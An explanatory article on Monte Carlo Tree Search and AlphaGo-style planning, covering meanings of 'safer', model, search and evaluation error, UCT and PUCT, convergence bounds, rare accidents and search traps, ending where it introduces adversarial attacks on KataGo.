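# Monte Carlo Tree Search and the Safety of AI Decisions: What Planning in a Simulator Can and Cannot Guarantee

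## Planning with a simulator, and what "safer" can mean

Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) is a method computer programs use to choose their next action. Before acting, the program simulates many possible futures from its current situation, spending more simulations on the options that have turned out well so far. Rémi Coulom named the method in 2006, in work on game-playing programs. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with neural networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

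Go suits Monte Carlo Tree Search unusually well because the rules fix exactly what each move does to the board. A simulated move therefore has the same effect as a real one, and a blunder can only lose a game. With a car or an aircraft, the simulator is an approximation, and a bad action can kill someone. It is harder to establish whether search makes decisions safer there than whether it wins games, partly because "safer" has several meanings, and a decision can be safer in one sense but not in another.

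### Deciding by simulation

MCTS is a form of decision-time planning. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to act from rewards, this usually means using a model of the world to find out which actions, taken in the current state, have good consequences (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). That model is the simulator. Engineers may write it by hand or fit it to data, and it only needs to produce a next situation and a reward for any action the planner tries. The chosen action is then taken in the real environment.

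A system can also use a simulator between decisions to improve its general behavior. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this background planning and distinguishes it from decision-time planning by when it happens. Background planning gives the system a ready-made response, which is useful when it must react quickly. Decision-time planning is slower at the moment of choice, but it uses all of its computation on the current situation.

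*Online Planning*, a chapter of Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), describes the usual routine as planning to a fixed depth, carrying out only the first action, seeing where that leads, and planning again. Replanning partly makes up for the limited depth because the planner can react again at every step, but it can't undo an action that has already gone wrong.

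The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts:

- the states the system can be in;
- the actions open to it in each state;
- the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action;
- the rewards, which are numbers attached to what happens.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state, or of an action in a state, is the total reward that follows from it on average, given a policy for later choices.

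Rewards that come later often count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. The horizon is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The planner must either ignore rewards beyond the horizon or estimate their value.

### A robot and a ledge

Suppose a robot has to cross a hillside. It can take a long route for a certain reward of 10, or a short route with four steps along a ledge. On each of these steps, it slips and falls with probability q, independently of the other steps. A fall ends the trip with a reward of −100, while arriving by the short route gives +20. Rewards are not discounted.

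The robot arrives only if it keeps its footing four times running, which has probability (1 − q)^4. So the probability of a fall is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^4

and the value of the short route is

20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p.

The two routes have the same average reward when 20 − 120p = 10, which gives p = 1/12 and q of about 2.15%. Below that value of q the short route has the higher average reward, and above it the long route does. Raising the slip probability per step from 1% to 3% is therefore enough to change which route is better on average.

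### Four meanings of "safer"

If q = 1%, the probability of a fall is 3.9% and the short route is worth about 15.3. Does a planner make the robot safer by moving it from the long route to the short one?

| Meaning of "safer" | Long route | Short route | Which is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average reward | 10 | 15.3 | Short |
| Better worst case | 10 | −100 | Long |
| Lower probability of catastrophe | 0% | 3.9% | Long |
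| Obedience to a limit of 5% on falls | Obeys | Obeys | Both pass |
| Obedience to a limit of 1% on falls | Obeys | Breaks it | Long |

Ordinary planners maximise the average score, which takes harm into account because each fall lowers the score by 100. A planner that avoids needless falls will therefore score better. But the average gives disasters no weight beyond their penalty. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview of the field, describes the standard criterion as risk-neutral. Enough small gains will always outweigh a rare catastrophe if its penalty is finite.

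A policy with a slightly higher average return can have a much worse worst case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example from Heger in which one policy has an average return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral planner chooses the first. In the worst case, however, the first policy returns 44 + 2γ while the second still returns 310 + 2γ, a difference of 266.

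A planner that considers only the worst case ignores probability. On the ledge, the worst case is −100 whether the robot slips once in a hundred steps or once in a billion. If the long route had even a minute chance of a fatal fall, the worst-case criterion would rate both routes the same. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested worst-case learning in a simulated cliff world in 2003, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

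"Worst case" also has two senses, which García and Fernández distinguish. In the first, the odds are known and the planner guards against the unluckiest outcome. In the second, the odds are uncertain and the planner guards against the least favourable of several plausible simulators, while still averaging over luck within each. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a more recent review, treats the second as the core of "robust" methods. For the robot, the first sense means planning as if it will fall, and the second means planning as if q is at the top of its plausible range. The second seems to deserve more attention in practice, because it allows routes with a small, well-measured risk.

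The probability of catastrophe is closer to what people usually mean by safety. Somebody has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, and the measure then treats them all as equally bad. García and Fernández note that methods which estimate this probability by trial and error have to reach the error states repeatedly, such as helicopter crashes and bankruptcies. A planner can simulate crashes repeatedly without causing real ones, but this estimates the crash rate in the simulator, which may differ from the real rate.

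Unlike the other criteria, a limit removes some options instead of ranking them, and the planner then picks the option with the best average from those that remain. The robot takes the ledge under a 5% limit on falls but walks round under a 1% limit. The result depends heavily on the threshold, which García and Fernández count as a main drawback. Many formal versions cap a policy's average total cost, so single trips can go far over the cap even when the average stays under it.

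Optimizing something other than the plain average also creates a technical problem. With averages, the best way to continue from the third ledge step is the same however the robot got there, so a planner can solve the problem piece by piece. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, this principle generally fails for risk-sensitive criteria, where part of the best overall policy may not be the best policy for that part of the problem, which is awkward for a system that replans at every step.

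### Three kinds of error

Even after the people in charge have decided what "safer" means, the planner can choose badly for several reasons, which are mostly unrelated to one another.

Search error is the gap between the planner's estimate after a finite number of simulations and the true answer within the simulator. The robot might simulate the short route ten times, happen to see no falls, and rate it at 20. Running more simulations, or distributing them better, will correct this error.

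Model error is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real environment does. If the simulator sets q at 1% but wet rock raises the real figure to 3%, the planner will choose the route with the lower average reward even with unlimited computing time, because more simulations only make its estimate from the wrong q more precise. Fixing this requires better data, a better simulator, or a plan that allows for the simulator being wrong. Better data may take a long time to collect, since a hundred trial steps would produce an average of one slip at 1% and three at 3%, which is little evidence for telling the two rates apart.

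Evaluation error is a wrong estimate of how good a state or an outcome is. It can come from a neural network that estimates values, a reward function, or a judge that scores results. Suppose the robot's designers scored a fall at −100 when the damage should be −1,000. At q = 1%, the short route's true value is about −20, but even with an exact simulator and a perfect search, the planner still sends the robot along the ledge unless the designers correct the scoring.

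Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, prove a bound in which these errors appear as separate terms. Their planner is not MCTS, but it shares the basic scheme: it looks H steps ahead in a learned model, adds up the rewards, and adds an estimate of value for the state where it stops. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

2 / (1 − γ^H) × [C + ε_p / 2 + γ^H ε_v]

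in average discounted reward. Here ε_p is the search error, the amount by which the plan falls short of the best H-step plan in the model. The largest error of the value estimate in any state is ε_v. The term C is proportional to the model error, which Sikchi and colleagues measure as the greatest distance, over all states and actions, between the predicted and the real probabilities of the next state. With an exact model C is zero.

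Because γ^H shrinks as H grows, looking further ahead makes a poor value estimate matter less. With γ = 0.99 and an exact model, a planner that looks one step ahead can lose up to 198 times the value error. At ten steps the multiplier is about 19. But the planner then depends on its model, and Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead helps when the value error dominates the model error. This is probably the most useful single guide to when to plan, but it concerns average reward, so a planner can stay within the bound and still have a terrible worst case. The bound also assumes the reward function is correct, so it doesn't account for errors such as the −100 penalty that should have been −1,000.

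In practice, errors in the simulator and the value function are also not always independent. *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models* (2023) notes that in decision-time planning, a learned value function may not be well defined on the states that a model predicts. If the simulator drifts into unrealistic states, the value function has no basis for scoring them, and the planner has to compare these unreliable scores with sound ones.

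### Why search might help, and why it might not

The most obvious reason to expect planning to improve safety is that a planner can predict harm before it happens. *Online Planning* gives the example of an aircraft that must climb or descend to avoid another, where a collision means being within 50 metres of altitude when the time to the encounter reaches zero. A planner that looks 10 seconds ahead gives its advice too late, because aircraft manoeuvre slowly and the other pilot's behaviour is uncertain. Looking 20 seconds ahead works better, though some cases need an earlier warning, and looking beyond 40 seconds brings no further benefit. A system without lookahead would need to have learned the right reaction to each of these encounters in advance.

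People can also inspect a plan, at least in principle, by looking at the future the planner predicted and asking whether it was plausible. Sikchi and colleagues mention a degree of explainability as one advantage of planning online, but their experiments measure rewards and broken constraints, not whether people can use the plans.

They do test a further advantage, that engineers can impose limits at the time of use. The safety version of their planner uses several learned models at once and requires a plan to stay under a cost limit in the most pessimistic of them. On tasks where a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, it earned more reward than three methods that learn without a model, needed far less experience, and was about as safe or safer. The results don't show how well the limit would hold on a physical machine.

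Planning in a simulator may not make decisions safer, because a search looks for whatever scores well in the simulator. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the main advantage of decision-time planning, quick adaptation towards the best behaviour, to planning with an accurate model. García and Fernández warn that people usually estimate models from noisy or insufficient data, and that the errors can be fatal in physical systems. A search also steers the planner towards errors that make an action look better than it is. For example, if a simulator of a hillside with fifty ledges leaves out the wind on one of them, a robot that copies routes from past successful trips may never go near that ledge, but a robot that searches will compare all fifty and choose that one because it looks unusually safe. A more thorough search will find it more reliably.

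## How Monte Carlo Tree Search chooses an action

With an exact simulator and unlimited time, a planner could try every sequence of actions, but Go has far too many sequences for this to be feasible. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a typical game lasts about 150 moves with about 250 legal choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games. Monte Carlo Tree Search samples a tiny fraction of them, so the quality of its decisions depends on which games it samples and how it scores them.

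Chess programs had long looked some moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a handwritten formula. That approach failed in Go. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) argues that an accurate formula is hard to write and that most Go positions are too unsettled to score without playing further. Some programmers instead scored a position by finishing the game many times with random moves and averaging the results. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, combined this method with a search tree that grew towards the better moves. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, a simple rule for choosing which move to explore next, and most later versions of the search are based on it.

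### One pass through the tree

The program keeps a tree in memory. The root is the current state, each branch is an action, and the node at the end of a branch is the state that the action leads to. Every node stores a visit count and the total of the results from the simulations that went through it. One simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, and does the same at each node below until it reaches one with an action it hasn't tried.
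2. Expansion: it tries that action in the simulator and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation: from the new node it plays on by a simple rule, such as random moves, until the game ends. This continuation is called a rollout, and the program keeps only its result.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the total, and one to the visit count, of every node on the path back to the root.

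The program repeats this until its time runs out and then acts:

```
function choose_action(current_state):
    root = node for current_state
    repeat until time runs out:
        node = root
        while node has no untried actions and is not an end state:
            node = child of node with the highest score      # selection
        if node is not an end state:
            node = new child for an untried action           # expansion
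        result = outcome of a rollout from node              # simulation
        for each node on the path back to root:              # backpropagation
            node.visits = node.visits + 1
            node.total  = node.total + result
    return the action at root with the most visits
```

In a two-player game the program also flips the sign of the result at alternate levels, because a win for one side is a loss for the other. When outcomes depend on chance, as on the robot's ledge, the simulator can return a different next state each time the program tries the same action. With enough visits, the averages reflect the odds of each outcome.

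Each simulation updates the root immediately, so the program can stop at any moment and still have an answer. Coulom contrasts this with an earlier method that produced new information only after each complete round of deepening. The tree also grows unevenly, many moves deep along promising lines and hardly at all elsewhere. To save memory, Crazy Stone added a node only when a simulated game reached a position that had already been visited once, and AlphaGo waited for about 40 visits.

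### Where to look next

Selection poses the same problem as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but its record may be luck, and a better machine may have started badly. Kocsis and Szepesvári treat every node of the tree as a separate row of machines, with one machine per action. The UCT score of an action is

mean value + c × √(ln N / n)

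The mean value is the average result of the simulations that took this action. N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of those visits in which the program chose this action. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as n grows, because an average of more results is more reliable, and it rises slowly with N while the program chooses other actions. Because the logarithm grows without limit, the program eventually tries every action again, even one with poor early results. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to the mean.

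Suppose a node has had 100 visits, c is 1.4, and there are three actions:

| Action | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

The search tries C next, although C has the worst average. If C's average stayed at 0.40, the search would try it twelve times in a row before B's score overtook C's. If C turned out better than its first ten results suggested, its average would rise and the search would keep trying it. If c were 0.2, A would have the highest score and the search would stay with it.

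The right value of c depends on the scale of the rewards. Kocsis and Szepesvári assume rewards between 0 and 1, and their analysis of a single decision then gives c = √2, or about 1.41. For a tree several steps deep, they multiply the bonus by the number of steps.

The robot from the previous section shows what can go wrong if the designers forget this. Its rewards run from −100 for a fall to +20 for a safe trip along the ledge. Suppose the first simulated trip along the ledge ends in a fall. The ledge then has a mean of −100, against 10 for the long route, and with c = 1.4 the bonus would need more than e^6,000 simulations to make up the difference. In practice, one unlucky sample would stop the search from ever trying the ledge again. If the designers rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, the search returns to the ledge on the seventh simulation. So a badly scaled reward can produce search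 error even when the simulator and the ranking of outcomes are both right.

### Lucky results and the final choice

The program has to turn many noisy results into one estimate per node. It can average all the results below the node or take the value of the best action there. Coulom tested both methods on 1,500 positions from 9×9 Go, comparing each estimate with a more careful one made after twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, averaging underestimated positions by 3.3 points of score, because the average includes poor moves that a good player would avoid. Taking the maximum overestimated them by 37 points on an 81-point board. With few simulations and many moves, the move with the highest value is probably the one with the luckiest results. After 262,144 simulations, both errors were below one point.

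Crazy Stone estimated a position's value by combining the average result of its simulations with the value of its best action. UCT uses only the average. Its selection rule sends most visits to the better actions, so the average moves towards the value of the best one. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the average converges to that value as the number of simulations grows.

Luck can also affect the final decision. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version returns the action with the highest average. Suppose time runs out just after the search has tried a fourth action, D, twice and won both times. D has an average of 1.0 from two simulations, while A has 0.55 from sixty, so this version would choose D. To avoid this, most programs choose the action with the most visits, which Silver, Huang and colleagues describe as less sensitive to outliers. AlphaGo searched for longer if the most visited move was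 not the one with the highest value.

Choosing the most-visited action is a sensible guard against search error, because an action can collect many visits only if its results remain good over many simulations. But it does not protect against errors in the simulator.

Crazy Stone won a 9×9 tournament against eight other programs, though Coulom attributed this largely to luck, since there were only six rounds. Against the established program GNU Go, it won 25% of games with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. Its losses came mostly from tactical sequences that were too deep for it. Coulom doubted that a single search over the whole board would be reasonable on a full 19×19 board.

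### What AlphaGo changed

DeepMind, Google's AI company, made the full Go board manageable by adding neural networks to the search. Its program AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions.

The suggestions are the policy prior. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on a Go server, and it learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. In the search, its probabilities change the selection rule to one called PUCT:

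mean value + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the network assigns to the action, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The bonus is now proportional to P, so the search starts with moves that have a high P. The bonus also falls faster with visits than in UCT, roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

If the network gives the same three actions, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and c is 1.4, their scores are about 0.69, 0.66 and 0.46. The search therefore tries A next, where UCT would have tried C. When there are 250 legal moves, using these probabilities saves a lot of work. It also makes the search depend on the network, because if C is the best move, the search will be slow to find it.

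A weaker player can be a better guide for the search. DeepMind trained the move network further by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and the new version beat the original in more than 80% of games when neither used search. Yet AlphaGo played better when the original guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, whereas the new version concentrated on a single best one.

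The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the training games. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, after which the two errors were nearly equal. One evaluation by this network came close to the accuracy of rollouts played by the improved move network, using 15,000 times less computation.

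AlphaGo kept fast rollouts and gave their results the same weight as the value network's estimates. Using both made it much stronger than using either alone. On the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other, AlphaGo on a single machine scored 2,890. It scored 2,416 without the value network and 2,177 without rollouts. The move network alone, with no search, scored 1,517.

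### Search results as training targets

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which dropped both the rollouts and the human games. A single network takes a position and produces both the move probabilities and the value. When the search reaches a new node, it evaluates the node once with this network instead of running the original method's "simulation" step, then passes the value back up the tree.

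The network learns from the search it guides. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records the share of visits each move received. These shares become the targets for the network's move probabilities. In the example above, visits of 60, 30 and 10 give targets of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The network had given B a probability of 0.35 and C a probability of 0.05, so training would lower B slightly and raise C. When the game ends, the program also records the winner, which becomes the target for the network's value.

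Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the value that the network predicted. π is the share of visits that each move received, p is the network's probability for that move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The left-hand part penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the sum penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's.

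Training the network to copy the search works because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone. The improved network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, so at the start its move suggestions and value estimates were useless, and the only reliable information came from the rules, which determine who has won when a game ends.

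A program that learns only from its own choices can keep repeating them and miss better ones. To reduce this risk, AlphaGo Zero mixed 25% random noise into the prior at the root during self-play, so that every move had some chance of a visit. It also chose each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probabilities proportional to the moves' visit counts. In evaluation games, where playing strength mattered, it always played the most visited move.

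### The record in Go, chess and shogi

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won the formal match 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they also played, which allowed less thinking time. For the March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, DeepMind used larger networks and trained them for longer.

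After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind also trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master used the same search method but some human knowledge, and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

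AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155 and losing 6. It also won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 60 million, so most of AlphaZero's advantage must have come from better choosing which positions to examine and better judging them.

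MCTS no longer leads in chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives 19 April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, an older technique that skips branches that provably won't affect the decision.

### How much the search contributes

The clearest evidence comes from giving the same network its turn with and without search:

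| Program | Network alone (Elo) | With search (Elo) | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds |
| Self-play chess program (2026) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations |

The two rows use different rating scales, so only ratings in the same row can be compared. In the AlphaGo Zero tournament, a lead of 200 points corresponded to winning about 75% of games. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would almost never beat the full program.

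But without search, the newer network was about as strong as the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier, which scored 3,144 in the same tournament using search on 176 graphics processors. The newer network had learned from millions of searches during training, so the gap in the table measures only what search adds during play, not what it contributed to training.

The chess figures come from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which also shows that the benefit shrinks as simulations increase. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per move added only 137 points, much less than earlier increases had. A smaller network, trained to imitate the main one, scored 2,873 with 100,000 simulations, while the main network scored about 3,114 with 10,000. In this case, using the better network improved the score more than searching ten times as much.

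Some recent chess networks use almost no search during play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes one that reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. However, it was trained on position and move values that another program, Stockfish, had already produced by searching, which took the equivalent of about 8,900 days of computing.

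*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out a drawback of copying a search. The training games come from a player that searches, and the copy, being weaker, gets into positions that such a player would have avoided. It has less practice in the positions where it most needs practice. Search at the moment of decision has an advantage because it works on whatever position has come up. The same would presumably hold for a robot that has strayed from its usual route, as long as the simulator is still accurate there.

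The selection rule also matters, and AlphaZero's rule, PUCT, isn't the best available. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compared several rules on 9×9 Go and chess, using the same networks so that only the search differed. PUCT was the weakest in almost every test.

### What Go made easy

These results are strong evidence that search improves decisions when conditions suit it. Go suits it in several ways that many practical problems don't:

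- The rules are exact. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero perfect knowledge of them, so model error was zero. (MuZero, a later program, learned its own simulator instead.)
- Both players see the whole board, and no dice are involved. The search starts from the true state, and each move has a single outcome. The robot on the hillside may not know whether the rock ahead is wet, and the same step can end in two different ways.
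- Simulation is cheap. AlphaGo's fast rollouts ran at about 1,000 per second on a single processor thread, and AlphaGo Zero completed its 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. Its three-day run produced 4.9 million games, which at 150 moves each makes more than a trillion simulations.
- There is a clear winner. The program can score a finished game by rule, so nobody has to decide how many points a bad outcome should cost, as the robot's designers did when they put a fall at −100.
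- Losing in training costs nothing. Each of those 4.9 million games ended in a loss for one side. A real robot that made as many trips along a ledge with a 1% chance of slipping at each step would fall about 190,000 times.

When a game can only be won or lost, a planner that maximises the average reward also minimises the probability of losing. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average is 1 minus twice the probability of losing, so two of the four meanings of "safer" coincide. These meanings differ when there are more than two results. In chess, where a draw counts as 0, a line that wins 60% of the time and loses 40% has an average reward of 0.2, which is higher than that of a certain draw. AlphaZero maximises the expected result, so it would choose that line despite the 40% chance of losing.

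Go also suits the type of neural network that DeepMind used, because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and don't change if the board is rotated or reflected (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero also succeeded in chess and shogi, which lack these symmetries, so they were probably helpful but not necessary. But all three games have exact rules, full information, simulations that need little computation, and losses that do no harm, so AlphaZero's success can't show how well the method would work without these conditions.

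## What the search misses when the simulator is exact

An exact simulator removes model error, but a planner can still choose badly if it runs too few simulations or misjudges the positions they reach. Theorists have proved that Monte Carlo Tree Search finds the best action if it runs for long enough, but that can take far longer than is practical. Researchers have beaten a superhuman Go program even when it searched for over an hour per move.

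### What the proofs guarantee

Kocsis and Szepesvári gave the original guarantee for UCT. It covers problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1. As the number of simulations t grows, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero, and for large t it is at most

C × (1/t)^[(ρ/2) × (Δ/36)²]

Here Δ is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, and C and ρ are positive constants not specified in the theorem. Because Δ is squared, the bound falls extremely slowly when the best two actions are close in value. With Δ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, halving the bound takes 2^259,200 times as many simulations.

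A bound like this is usually far too pessimistic. When Kocsis and Szepesvári tried UCT on random two-player game trees, the number of simulations it needed grew roughly as the square root of the number of possible games. Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, did about as well.

The proof also has a gap, which Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe. UCT's logarithmic bonus suits a slot machine with fixed odds, where an average that is far from the truth becomes exponentially rare as results accumulate. Inside a tree, an action's results depend on what the search chooses further down, and those choices keep changing, so misleading averages are probably more common than the bonus allows for. Shah and colleagues replaced it with a bonus proportional to N^(1/4) / n^(1/2), where N is again the number of visits to the node and n the number to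 the action. They proved that the error in the root's value is then at most

δε₀ + a term of order t^(−1/2)

where ε₀ is the largest error in the value estimates at the leaves, and δ is a factor below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree.

The t^(−1/2) term means that reducing the search error tenfold takes a hundred times as many simulations. The other term doesn't contain t, so if the leaf estimates are wrong, part of that error can remain however long the search runs. The bound also applies to the value estimate, not the choice of action, so if the values of two actions differ by less than the error, the planner can still choose the worse one.

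The theorem covers a single decision-maker with discounted rewards, so it doesn't strictly apply to Go. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the theorem also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so it doesn't cover the robot's ledge example. Cömer and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes in 2025.

Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls the t^(−1/2) rate "dispiriting" and shows that a simpler method converges faster, at a rate of order (ln t)/t. The method treats each complete policy as one slot machine and applies the bandit rule to all of them. But it has to try every policy at least once before the rate applies, and the number of policies is usually enormous. A problem with 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million.

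### A tree that misleads the search

The worst case for UCT is much worse than slow convergence. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a simple example. In a ten-step version, the planner can stop or continue at each step. Stopping immediately earns 0.9, stopping at the next step earns 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Continuing all ten times earns 1. The best plan is to continue every time, but until the search has reached the end, everything it has sampled favors stopping earlier.

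UCT stops unless the bonus for uncertainty outweighs the difference in reward. This happens at every step, so each extra visit deep in the tree requires many visits higher up. With a bonus of the form N^(1/4) / n^(1/2), the number of visits at one step must be at least the square of the number at the next step, divided by D⁴, where D is the number of steps. This repeated squaring makes the total number of visits grow doubly exponentially with depth. The growth is even faster with UCT's own logarithmic bonus.

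*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and extends the result to PUCT, the rule that AlphaZero uses. For 20 steps, an exploration constant of 4 and a prior that rates both actions equally, the paper's formula gives at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search first earns the reward of 1. Trying every sequence of 20 two-way choices would take about a million simulations. The result is compatible with the t^(−1/2) rate because that rate omits a constant factor, which can be huge for a deep tree.

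The example is artificial. A program that remembers which lines it has finished and never repeats them would avoid the problem, so Orseau and Munos have to assume an infinite tree for their bound to hold. A policy prior that favoured continuing would also help. A planner that stops immediately loses only 0.1, but the loss could be much larger in a two-player game, where the hidden path may be the opponent's winning combination.

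Coquelin and Munos also propose fixing the problem by increasing the bonus exponentially with the depth remaining below a node. This gives a much better worst case, but the search then divides its simulations almost evenly between the actions for a time exponential in the depth, even when one branch is obviously better. It therefore loses most of the selectiveness that made the method practical.

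### Rare accidents

Even in a very small tree, the search can miss a danger by chance. Suppose the simulator correctly gives the robot a 1% chance of slipping on each of the ledge's four steps. The probability that fifty simulated trips, or 200 steps, include no fall is 0.99^200, or about 13%. When that happens, the planner estimates that the short route is worth 20 and that the risk of falling is zero.

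This mistake does no harm if the planner only has to maximise the average reward, because the true value of 15.3 is still higher than the long route's 10. But it is serious if the planner has to keep the risk of a fall below 1%, because the true risk is 3.9% and the sample contains no sign that the planner is about to break the limit.

The average can also be wrong. At a slip probability of 3%, the short route is worth only 6.2, so the robot should walk round. But in about 31% of sets of fifty simulated trips, the robot falls four times or fewer, and the planner then rates the short route above 10.

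Rarer dangers take many more simulations to detect. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, the planner needs 75 simulated trips when the risk per trip is 3.9%, and about 30,000 when it is one in 10,000. All of those trips have to follow that route, but a search with many options divides its simulations among them.

UCT's selection rule helps by correcting overconfidence sooner than excessive caution, provided that enough simulations remain. If an action's early simulations happen to miss a danger, its estimate is too high, so the search visits it more often and tends to find the danger. An action with unusually bad early results gets few further visits, so its estimate stays too low for longer.

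Engineers can also avoid relying on luck in two ways that standard MCTS does not use. If they can read the slip probability from the simulator, they can calculate 1 − 0.99^4 directly. Or they can make the simulator produce slips more often than they really occur and give each one proportionally less weight.

### Search traps

Averaging is more misleading when an opponent chooses the bad outcome than when it happens by chance. Suppose a chess program is evaluating a capture, and the opponent has 30 possible replies, of which 29 lose and one wins. Any competent opponent will play the winning reply, so the capture is a blunder. But if the program tried the replies at random, it would win 97% of its simulations, and running more of them wouldn't change that figure. Such a position is usually called a search trap. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's random game trees, the error rate of plain sampling levelled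 off while it was still substantial, whereas UCT kept improving.

UCT improves because it also selects the opponent's moves, favouring those that have done well for the opponent. If the winning reply wins immediately, UCT finds it by the time it has tried all 30 replies, and then concentrates on it. A sacrifice that wins only several moves later is harder to find. Suppose the opponent needs three exact moves in a row, with 30 choices each time, and the program's answers in between are forced. Random play gets all three right once in 27,000 attempts on average. In nearly all the other simulations the opponent has given away a piece for nothing, so the sacrifice looks like one of the worst replies and gets few visits.

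Even after the search finds the refutation, it may keep favoring the capture, because the earlier wins still count in the average. Suppose the capture has won 970 of its first 1,000 simulations and the best alternative wins 60%. Even if every simulation of the capture now loses, its average needs another 617 losses to fall below 60%. A program that plays its most-visited move would take longer still to switch, because the alternative would then have to overtake a move with more than 1,600 visits. So the rule that protects the program against lucky results also slows its response to a refutation. AlphaGo searched for longer when the most-visited move didn't have the highest value, which would presumably reduce this problem.

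Alpha-beta search scores a move by the opponent's best reply instead of averaging. It covers every reply that could matter, down to a fixed depth, so one refutation within that depth is enough to reject the move. How well it handles anything beyond that depth depends on how accurately the program scores the positions where it stops. The computation required rises steeply with depth. Chess has far fewer legal moves than Go, so alpha-beta can search much deeper in chess with the same computation.

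### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go programs depend on a neural network to judge positions whose dangers lie too many moves ahead to simulate. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable these judgments are by training an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play and searches in much the same way as AlphaZero.

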